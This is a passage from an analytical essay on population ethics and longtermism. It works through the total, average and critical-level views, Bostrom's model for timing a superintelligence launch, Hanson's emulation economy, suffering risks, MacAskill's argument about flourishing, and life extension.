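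The result also depends heavily on the value of c. At 0.05, Settlement scores 5 × 10¹⁵, about half as much as Continuation. At 0.1 it scores 0, and at 1 it is by far the worst of the three. A choice of c that hardly affects small populations can reverse the judgment of very large ones, and there is no obvious way to choose between 0.05 and 1.

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling, so the first billion lives add a lot of value, but a billion more on top of 10¹⁷ add almost nothing. These views can be close to the total view for small populations and are close to the average view for large ones.

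### What happens when everyone else is included

The total and critical-level views are additive, meaning that each life has a value that doesn't depend on who else exists. The average and variable-value views are not additive, so people who hold them seem not to have to care about astronomical numbers of lives. Tarsney and Thomas showed that they largely do have to care if the "background population", the people and animals who exist whatever we choose, is big enough.

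Suppose the background contains Z individuals with average welfare z, and we add F people with average welfare f. The overall average changes by:

(f − z) × F / (Z + F)

If Z is much larger than F, the change is close to (f − z) × F / Z. Doubling the number of new people then doubles the improvement, as it would on an additive view. The new lives count as an improvement only if f is greater than z. The average view therefore comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is z, the background average.

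Tarsney and Thomas proved the same for variable-value views. They also showed that several views concerned with equality come to resemble prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off.

The background could be very large. Even if only mammals count, and just 10¹¹ were alive at any one time over the past 66 million years, with lifespans of ten years, 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. Counting vertebrates over 500 million years raises the total to at least 5 × 10²⁰.

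On the average view, including the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals brings Settlement much closer to Continuation. If the mammals' average lifetime welfare is zero, the overall averages are about 0.015 for Continuation, 0.076 for Longevity and 0.013 for Settlement. Settlement then scores 87 per cent as much as Continuation, up from a thousandth as much without the mammals. This is close to the result on total welfare, where the two tie.

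Tarsney and Thomas also calculated how much more valuable it would be to secure a long future than to help people now. They compared securing a future of 10¹⁷ people with welfare 2 to raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5, again with a background average of zero.

| Background population | Value of securing the future, relative to helping present people |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
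| 10¹³ | 4,000 times |
| 10²⁰ | 40 million times |
| Critical-level view, for comparison | 40 million times |

An average utilitarian might reply that we should ignore everyone we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. They add that it can bring people with identical values into conflict, such as two people who each care only about the average welfare of those who live after their own decision.

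Anna chooses first. She can create one person at welfare 0, who will be gone before Ben decides, or one at −1, who will be alive after he decides. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben will create the one at 6. If she creates the person at −1, he will create the three at 5, because more people dilute the bad life. Anna counts everyone, including the person who is gone, so she compares averages of 3 and 3.5 and deliberately creates the unhappy person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

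Another reply is that a mouse should count for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas treated all mammals as mice, weighted them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and still got about 2.3 × 10¹³ human equivalents, over a thousand times the present human population.

Their result supports the idea that a large future can matter enormously, but it gives much less support to counting lives as a measure of how good that future is. The value of each extra life still depends on f − z. Settlement's lives would probably count as a small improvement if most of the background consists of short-lived wild animals with welfare near zero, but they would make the universe worse if it consists of flourishing alien civilisations.

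On the average view, the number of lives also stops mattering once the future population is much larger than the background. With a background of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals and the same average welfare in both futures, adding 10⁵⁴ lives changes the average only about eight times as much as adding 10¹⁷. Judged by the number of lives, the larger future is 10³⁷ times better. The average view would be sensitive to that difference only if the background included other civilisations on a similar scale.

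### Extra lives and prevented deaths

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, and a person who never exists isn't worse off for it. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side starts from roughly this position and denies that raising the chance of someone's existence benefits them.

When he reasons as a utilitarian, he calculates how many expected lives that position would give up. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving and spreading, and 10¹⁸ people could live if it does. The expected number is then 10¹⁶. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million adds 100 million expected lives. If they helped people today instead, they might prevent 10,000 early deaths. Choosing to prevent those deaths means treating each one prevented as worth more than 10,000 extra lives.

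Giving extra lives less weight than prevented deaths doesn't change much. If each extra life were worth only a thousandth of a prevented death, 100 million of them would still equal 100,000 prevented deaths, ten times as many as the alternative. Large numbers of extra lives would stop outweighing prevented deaths only if extra lives counted for nothing, or if their combined value had a limit.

Giving no weight to the lives an outcome makes possible leads to the non-identity problem. Climate policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations, entirely different people would exist under a different policy. People born into a hotter world can't complain that another policy would have been better for them, because they would not have existed under it. If only benefits to particular people count, it is hard to explain why we should protect the climate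 for people living two centuries from now.

The non-utilitarian tries to keep what is plausible in both positions by suggesting that it is good for future people to be better off, but that the number of people is neutral. Karnofsky used the three worlds to argue against this compromise.

Most people agree that preventing a life of unbearable suffering is good. If preventing a good life is neutral, then every birth risks harm with no chance of a compensating benefit, and extinction starts to look desirable. Karnofsky imagines that survival has a 99 per cent chance of leading to a flourishing civilisation and a 1 per cent chance of an equally large dystopia. Someone who thinks that gamble worth taking for the sake of the people who would live must give the flourishing lives some positive value. The argument leaves out other reasons for taking it, such as the interests of people now alive.

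By the end, the non-utilitarian feels cornered but not persuaded. He suggests that extra lives might matter less after some point, as on a variable-value view, and then refuses to choose a theory. Karnofsky sympathised with both sides. If these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on it, but probably not most. That seems a sensible way to handle the disagreement, although it is a judgement about how much to trust the theories and doesn't follow from any of them.

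### What makes extinction bad

Someone who rejects the value of extra lives can still think extinction would be terrible. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.3 billion people, many of them in pain and some knowing that nothing they cared about would survive. Some philosophers hold that these deaths and this suffering are all that would be bad about it. On their view, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably.

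The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be among the greatest of crimes. Parfit sharpened the disagreement by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. If only the deaths matter, the second war is about 1 per cent worse than the first, because it kills another 83 million people. If lost future lives also matter, it could be more than 10,000 times worse, because the survivors of the first war might have produced the 10¹⁴ lives of Continuation.

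Besides preventing future lives, extinction would end science, music and every project that people hoped their successors would finish, and nobody would remember the dead. These losses don't grow in proportion to the population. If 99 per cent of humanity died, the 83 million survivors could carry on most of what we value about civilisation. A person who cares mainly about civilisation's continuation would therefore think extinction far worse than that loss, but would see little reason to prefer Settlement's ten trillion people to Continuation's ten billion. Counting lives does not distinguish the value of humanity's survival from that of its expansion, although many people value only its survival.

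A few philosophers argue that it would be better if there were no more people. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, so on his view more future lives make a future worse. But he rejects killing as a way to bring about extinction.

### Maximising the life expectancy of people now alive

If only people who already exist count, Continuation, Longevity and Settlement differ in value only in how they affect people now alive. Longevity would be best if we lived long enough to get its thousand-year lifespans, and Settlement's extra people would add nothing. The remaining life expectancy of people now alive would then be a natural replacement for the number of lives as a measure.

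Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used this measure to ask when to launch machines far more intelligent than humans. In 2003, he had argued that a small reduction in risk was worth millions of years of delay. In the 2026 paper, he set future generations aside and compared the technology to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without the technology.

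In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching now is better than never launching if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 per cent

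The highest acceptable risk depends on how much longer people would live. It would be 33 per cent if success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, and 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good.

This version doesn't allow for waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore let the risk fall steadily over time, while people continue to die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. Suppose the initial risk is p, safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, and the annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ afterwards. The best delay is:

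t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to three initial risks. The last row gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
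| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful. The last row doesn't depend on the initial risk. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is as soon as the chance of killing everyone is down to 19 per cent, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

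That threshold depends partly on the constant death rate. One death in 40 people a year is 2.5 per cent, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6 per cent instead of 19, and a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is probably between nine and 20 years.

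Bostrom tested other assumptions. Discounting later years at 3 per cent a year lengthens the nine-year delay to about eleven. Assuming that life after the launch is better shortens the delays, and assuming that people are more cautious about risking their remaining years lengthens them. A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence could justify waiting decades. The old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy would, so giving priority to the worst off would tend to bring the date forward.

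In a more elaborate version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. A pause is most useful just before deployment, and the best length is often a few months or a few years. Bostrom summed this up as moving quickly to build the system and slowly to deploy it.

He said that the models do not by themselves support any policy. Nobody controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret programmes or become a permanent ban. He left out digital minds and other considerations he called "arcane", along with all future generations.

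Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk, called the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!*, saying it let Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them. He also objected that the analysis measures mostly welfare and neglects what people want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and he expected that most would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of annihilation in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thought a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom did not discuss.

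Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers. He said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. He had studied the opposite stance in the same way in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

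Those replies justify studying the model, but they don't answer the point about consent. An average life expectancy also doesn't show how the years are distributed. Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 96 per cent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each would be acceptable under the simple rule, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

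Even a limited concern for later generations delays the recommended launch date considerably. When the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended wait under Bostrom's original death rates is nine years. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6.

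## Quality of life

Estimates of the lives lost through delay or extinction usually assume that those lives would be good. Bostrom stated this assumption in 2003, when he calculated the potential lives lost by settling the Virgo Supercluster slowly. He called it weak, meaning easy to satisfy, because people commonly suppose that even present human lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a life worth living.

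His second reason shows only that the civilisation could provide good lives. It might not do so, because the energy and matter that would improve one person's life could support another person instead.

### Sharing fixed resources

Suppose N people share fixed resources R equally, so that each consumes c = R / N. N is largest when each share is cut to subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive. Life at subsistence may not be worth living. Let c₀ be the consumption at which welfare is zero, the threshold for a life worth living. If subsistence is below c₀, everyone in the largest possible population has a life not worth living. If subsistence equals c₀, everyone has zero welfare, so total welfare is zero however large the population is.

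Maximising total welfare gives a different answer. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, which a logarithm expresses. Welfare per person is then ln(c / c₀), which is zero at c₀, and the total is:

W = N × ln(R / (N × c₀))

An extra person adds their own welfare to the total but takes a little consumption from everyone else. With logarithmic welfare, the others' combined loss is always 1, so:

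dW/dN = ln(R / (N × c₀)) − 1

The total stops rising when the logarithm equals 1, which happens when:

R / N = e × c₀ ≈ 2.7 × c₀

This is a maximum, because dW/dN falls as N grows. The best population is R / (e × c₀), about 37 per cent of the number who could live at c₀. The table shows the effect of choosing a different population.

| Population, relative to the best | Consumption per person | Welfare per person | Total welfare, relative to the maximum |
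|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 c₀ | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 c₀ | 1.7 | 85% |
| 1 | 2.7 c₀ | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4 c₀ | 0.3 | 61% |
| 2.7 | c₀ | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.7 c₀ | −0.4 | −155% |

A population half the best size loses 15 per cent of the possible welfare, while one twice the best size loses 39 per cent. At four times the best size, the future is worse than one with no people. Anyone unsure of the best population should therefore err towards a smaller one.

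On the total view, aiming for far too few people also loses a lot of value. Suppose that 10 kilowatts of sunlight, roughly what it takes to feed one person, is just enough for a life worth living. Total welfare is then highest at 27 kilowatts per person, and the Sun could support about 1.5 × 10²² people at that level if they had enough matter for their habitats. Newberry allowed 15 megawatts per person. His people would be much better off, but there would be about 550 times fewer of them, and their total welfare would be only about 1 per cent of the maximum.

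The factor of 2.7 comes from the logarithm. For other welfare functions, the best share is the one at which a newcomer's welfare equals everyone else's combined loss:

w(c) = c × w′(c)

Here w′(c) is the rate at which welfare rises with consumption. Economists use a number η to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and η is 1 for the logarithm. The best share is then c₀ × η^(1/(η − 1)), which is 4c₀ when η is 0.5, 2c₀ when η is 2, and about 1.7c₀ when η is 3. If extra consumption never lost its value, η would be zero and the best future would give everything to one person. The best share also depends on the ethical theory. With logarithmic welfare and a critical level of 1, it rises to e² × c₀, or about 7.4c₀.

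The calculations so far assume that everyone has the same c₀. With logarithmic welfare, the most welfare a unit of resources can produce is 1 / (e × c₀), so a mind with a thousandth of a human's c₀ could produce a thousand times as much from the same resources. On the total view, the best policy would then be to give all resources to such minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, identified mass production as one way digital minds could acquire stronger claims to resources than any human has.

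### Copied workers

Competition could push consumption below the best level even if nobody wanted to maximise the number of lives. Hanson studied an economy of emulations in which copying a worker is cheap. Employers make another copy whenever it would earn more than it costs to run. Each copy adds to the supply of labour, so wages fall until another copy would barely cover the cost of its hardware, which leaves trillions of workers living close to subsistence.

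When Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, and others pressed Hanson on whether he would welcome this, he compared it with a future without emulations. He saw the difference as trillions of extra lives, all worth living and about as good as human ones. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. Armstrong wanted better lives instead of more of them. He said that to avoid the subsistence economy, he would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, himself, or any copy of him.

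Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to believe that the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. Anyone who believed that would have to see their own good life as a rare exception and would want to stop change so that people like them stayed in charge. Armstrong denied this, saying he wanted plenty of change towards more excitement, freedom and fun, but not towards a world with little choice and a great deal of death.

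Hanson and Armstrong were partly making different comparisons. If the workers consume 10 per cent more than c₀ and welfare is logarithmic, their lives add to total welfare, as Hanson said, but they add only about 24 per cent of what the same resources could produce with fewer people. Armstrong could therefore accept that the workers' lives are worth living and still consider their future a bad use of resources.

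Their disagreement also depends on c₀, the level of consumption at which welfare is zero. If the workers consume 10 per cent less than c₀, total welfare is negative, at about −32 per cent of the possible maximum. Competition drives wages towards the cost of running a mind, and there is no reason for that cost to be slightly above c₀ rather than slightly below it.

It is hard to tell how good even a human life must be to be worth living. One commenter argued that people show they value their lives by staying alive. Others replied that some people stay alive to improve the world, although they consider their own lives not worth living. A translator looking back over 56 years could not tell whether the good outweighed the bad. The translator did not want to die, but would have asked why anyone should want to create another person to live the same life.

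Hanson expected most emulations to value their lives even if those lives were hard or short. But a mind can want something that feels bad, and an economy that selects for willing workers would favour minds that want to keep living no matter how they feel.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out that employers might only need to find people willing to be copied at low wages. Another suggested that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree without asking for assurances about how the copies would be treated. Such consent is poor evidence about the copies' welfare, because the people who give it will not live the copies' lives.

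Low pay would not necessarily make emulations miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned against imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. He thought how people feel at work now was somewhat more relevant. An emulation might enjoy its work so much that consumption hardly affected its welfare, and the formula for c would then be a poor guide.

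Another objection is that employers might delete whole groups of workers whenever better ones became available, and that a recession could kill as many as a failed harvest. Hanson answered that a high death rate would not necessarily cause much fear of death, because that fear depends on psychology and on how people think about the end of a copy. *Superintelligence 18* reproduces a passage in which he says that if people study the details and still want to "disown" such descendants, he cannot confidently say they are wrong.

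### When competition removes what people value

Hanson's workers at least have human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if digital minds could also edit themselves and competition kept favoring the most productive ones. He described two ways most of what people value could disappear while the population kept growing.

In the first scenario, minds gradually hand over their thinking to standard programs. An emulation that uses a fast program for arithmetic outcompetes one that calculates for itself, and the same may be true of language, planning and judgement. Eventually, the economy might consist of programs exchanging results, with nobody left who feels anything.

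In the second, the workers remain conscious but lose everything except work. Humans joke, dance and make music partly because these activities once showed potential mates and allies that a person was healthy and clever. Digital workers could prove their abilities with a direct test, so time spent dancing would only put them at a disadvantage.

Bostrom presented these as possibilities, without claiming they were likely. He thought preventing them might require a single worldwide authority that could restrain competition or change what it rewards. Such an authority would also be dangerous, since its mistakes would affect everyone.

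The number of working systems would grow steadily in both histories, but in the first, the number of beings with any welfare would fall to zero.

### Lives worse than nothing

Some lives contain so much suffering that it would be better if nobody had to live them, but a count of lives treats each of these as a gain. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

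They describe three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may suffer terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers more than everyone in Earth's history has. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the lives that will ever be lived.

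The three invented futures below each contain 10¹⁷ lives, as many as Settlement. The last column uses Sotala and Gloor's simplified scoring, with +1 for a mostly happy life and −1 for a mostly unhappy one.

| Future | Mostly happy lives | Mostly unhappy lives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life in 1,000 is hellish | 9.99 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 9.98 × 10¹⁶ |
| 60% are unhappy among the first 1% of lives, then 10% | 8.95 × 10¹⁶ | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ |
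| 60% are unhappy throughout | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | −2 × 10¹⁶ |

The first future has the highest score only because a life of torture lowers the total no more than a mildly unhappy one does. If each life of torture scored −1,000, the 10¹⁴ victims would slightly outweigh everyone else.

Even a tiny fraction of a large enough population is a huge number of people. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds around a single star. If one in a billion of them suffered terribly, there would be 10¹⁶ victims at any one time, about 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

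Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients as evidence that survival can be worse than death. A majority said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. Most of these judgements were about conditions the patients had only imagined. Sotala and Gloor see stronger evidence in the fact that some people with serious conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

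Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. They would accept the first or second future if so many happy lives could not exist without the suffering, but they would never accept the third. Other people think that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture, or that helping people who exist matters more than creating happy ones. On an Epicurean or Buddhist view, happiness is the absence of suffering, so creating happy people adds nothing. Someone with any of these beliefs might prefer an empty universe to all three futures.

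Because of this disagreement, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for ways to reduce either extinction risk or suffering risk without increasing the other. They expect that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent astronomical suffering.

### Reasons to expect a good or a bad future

On the total view, preventing extinction would make the outcome worse if the average future life would be bad. The social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis has collected arguments on both sides and doubts that human expansion through space has a highly positive expected value.

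One reason for optimism is that violence, oppression, disease and poverty have all declined. But the same civilisation built factory farms, and surveys in the United States show little change in happiness since 1972. Another is that people generally want good things for themselves, and technology gives them more control over what happens. But much of the worst suffering today, such as that of caged chickens, is an unintended side effect of what people want.

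The most important argument about digital minds seems to be about power. Minds that can suffer will protect themselves if they can also bargain, refuse or leave. But if most of them are small, powerless and owned by someone else, they will depend on their owners' goodwill, and animals in a similar position have fared badly. Owners might even torture minds to threaten a rival who cares about those minds.

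Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways. About 30 per cent of the results were highly negative, 40 per cent weakly negative and 30 per cent weakly positive. These percentages show how much the answer varied with the method, not the probability of a bad future. Anthis regards the scores as subjective and advises treating them with great caution. He concludes that we should work on the quality of the long-term future before trying to increase its population.

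A simple threshold shows how confident an optimist has to be. Suppose the future will be either good, with probability q, or bad, with the same number of equally intense lives. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, survival has positive expected value when:

q > k / (1 + k)

With equal weights, a good future only has to be more likely than a bad one. If suffering counts four times as much, q has to be above 80 per cent.

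### Survival and flourishing

A good future can also fall far short of what was possible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the overall expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. He measures F as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

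For illustration, he uses an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, figures he says are close to his own view.

| Case | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The arithmetic is correct, and perfect flourishing adds 36 times as much as perfect survival. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival. In general, the ratio of the two gains is:

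S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S))

The ratio is 1 when S and F are equal and 9,801 when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. The conclusion therefore depends on S, the probability of survival, being higher than F, the degree of flourishing. The ratio also leaves out how hard each is to improve. MacAskill suspects that flourishing is harder, and he claims only that work on survival and work on flourishing are of roughly similar priority.

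The 10 per cent figure means that a guarantee of the future we should expect is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. People who would much prefer the guarantee must think that F is higher than 10 per cent.

### A narrow target

MacAskill's low value for F rests on the claim that near-best futures are a narrow target. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test this claim against a "common-sense utopia", which they argue could still miss most of the value available. In this future, a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

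They first argue that people easily overlook huge moral mistakes. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, the subjection of women or cruel punishment, often without seeing anything wrong. People of nearly every moral outlook can find a comparable failure today. Someone concerned about animals can point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms each year, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to inequality.

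Such questions would remain even in a rich and free society. It might fill space with blissful minds that have no friends and no knowledge, which would be nearly ideal if only pleasure matters but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. Digital minds might also live happily for an hour and then stop. On the total view, those short lives could add a great deal of value, but on a critical-level view each might count as a loss.

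In a second argument, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. A very low value for any one factor makes the product very low. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value in that range, the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a best feasible future of about 0.48, the 99.9th percentile in this model. Elsewhere they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which works out at about 0.64. By that definition, the average future reaches about 5 per cent of that value, and only about one future in 160 reaches half of it.

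The third argument is that different uses of the same resources may produce very different amounts of value. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If possible experiences vary even more widely, most of the achievable value may come from a few kinds of life that people would be unlikely to choose by chance.

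If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a near-best future also has to be enormous. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. A future has to be just as large to score well on the number of lives. The common-sense utopia would enable 10¹⁸ lives if it lasted a billion years, whereas the reachable universe might hold 2 × 10⁵⁴ digital lives.

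### Objections to the narrow target

Many people will reject the idea that value grows with size in this way. They may think a future can only be so good, and that a hundred billion happy people come close to that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most views with such a limit are demanding in other ways.

Suppose the common-sense utopia, around a single star, achieves half of the maximum value of good things, that bad things have a matching limit, and that we add up good and bad things separately. If a civilisation spreads to 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, these fill the equivalent of one star system. They cancel at least half of the maximum good, so the civilisation achieves no more than half of the achievable value, however well everyone else lives.

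Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this. But then, if vast amounts of good and bad exactly balanced across a million galaxies, adding one happy star system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible. To me it seems less implausible than the claim that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people fall almost entirely short, so the choice between these views is closer than they suggest.

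They also considered how to act when unsure which view is right. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The table uses their illustrative values, with the near-best future valued as the best feasible future and the dystopia as the worst.

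| View of value | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Simple average | 0.53 | −333 |

The simple average favours caution, almost entirely because the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the third view. But this average treats the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it is, and one of the other scales they tried strongly favours the ambitious option.

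*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the more basic objection that a product of factors between 0 and 1 can never describe a future worse than extinction. If one of the five factors could take any value from −1 to 1, the average value of the future would be zero, and improving the other four would make bad futures worse by as much as it made good ones better. Letting every factor go below zero would not fix the model either, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number.

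In a separate discussion of suffering, MacAskill tentatively gives it four to ten times the weight of happiness. By the threshold above, a good future would then have to be at least 80 to 91 per cent likely if bad futures were as large as good ones. He expects suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness, and suspects that work on those opportunities matters more.

The factors may also depend on one another. A society that reasons well about animals may also reason well about digital minds. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6, more than five times as much as when they are independent. If there were instead a hundred independent factors, perfecting one would double the value of the future from about 10⁻³⁰ to 2 × 10⁻³⁰, too small a gain to justify much effort. The case for improving the future is strongest when only a few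 things need to go right, or when one improvement helps with many of them.

Finally, a narrow target may still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this comparison and accept that future people might agree on what is best, or might trade so that groups with different values each get most of what they want.

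## Longer lives and enhanced people in a population of the same size

A future can become much better without its population growing. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) listed population growth, quality of life and the transformation of human biology as separate questions about the long run, and a count of lives covers only the first.

Suppose everyone in Continuation became healthier, wiser and five times as happy, while the population stayed at ten billion and lifespans at 100 years. The number of lives would stay at 10¹⁴, but total welfare would rise from 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁶, the same as in Longevity. Longevity's whole advantage over Continuation in total welfare therefore comes from better years. Its thousand-year lifespans add nothing to the total, because people live ten times as long but only a tenth as many people ever live.

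### When longer lives lower the count

In a population of fixed size, each death allows one birth. About 100 million people die and 100 million are born each year in Continuation, compared with ten million of each in Longevity. The formula P × T / L therefore gives a higher score to the future with more deaths.

The result changes if the number of births is fixed instead. With B births a year, the number of lives is B × T and the population settles at B × L. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the population and the number of life-years but doesn't change the number of lives.

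Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, expect something closer to this second case. The world's population will probably peak and decline this century, so lower death rates would only slow the decline, and the same number of people would live more and better years. At 1.66 children per woman, for example, about 19 billion people are still to be born. Those 19 billion people would live about 1.4 trillion years in total with 75-year lifespans, or 2.9 trillion with 150-year lifespans.

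Kuruc and Manley estimated that delaying age-related decline by 20 years would raise annual income per person by at least 50 per cent. About half of the gain would come from a smaller share of dependents. The other half is less certain, because it depends on how much a larger population raises everyone's productivity. They valued the extra years themselves at at least a further 30 per cent of income.

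A fixed population is more plausible once people fill the available space. If sunlight limits how many people can live around a star, longer lives there mean fewer births.

### Singer's case against a life-extending drug

The philosopher Peter Singer used a fixed population to argue that some life extension would make the world worse. In "Research into aging", a 1991 chapter in *Life Span Extension: Consequences and Open Questions*, edited by Frédéric Ludwig, he asked whose interests should guide such research. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who disagrees with him, summarised the argument in a 2009 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

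Singer imagined a drug that slows ageing from middle age onwards and extends the average life from about 75 years to about 150. During the extra years, people are about as healthy as those now in their sixties and seventies, and life has lost some of its freshness, so they are slightly less happy than before. Limited resources require population control with or without the drug, but only half as many people can be born if it is used.

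If each of the first 75 years is worth 5 units of happiness and each later year is worth 4, a population of one billion has the following totals over 150 years:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Life-years | 150 billion | 150 billion |
| Average happiness per year | 5 | 4.5 |
| Happiness per life | 375 | 675 |
| Total happiness | 750 billion | 675 billion |

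The drug halves the number of lives and lowers total happiness by 10 per cent, although each person gets 80 per cent more happiness over a lifetime. Singer concluded that we should not develop it.

The 675 billion is Blackford's figure, as quoted in Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells*. The article describes the two societies as having one and two billion people at any one time, but these must be the numbers of lives over the period. If the long-lived society were half the size, its total happiness would be less than half the other's. Kazez (2010) makes the same mistake in *Life extension puzzle continued*, which compares ten billion short lives worth 100 each (one trillion in total) with five billion long ones worth 190 each (950 billion). The five billion is again the number of lives over the period.

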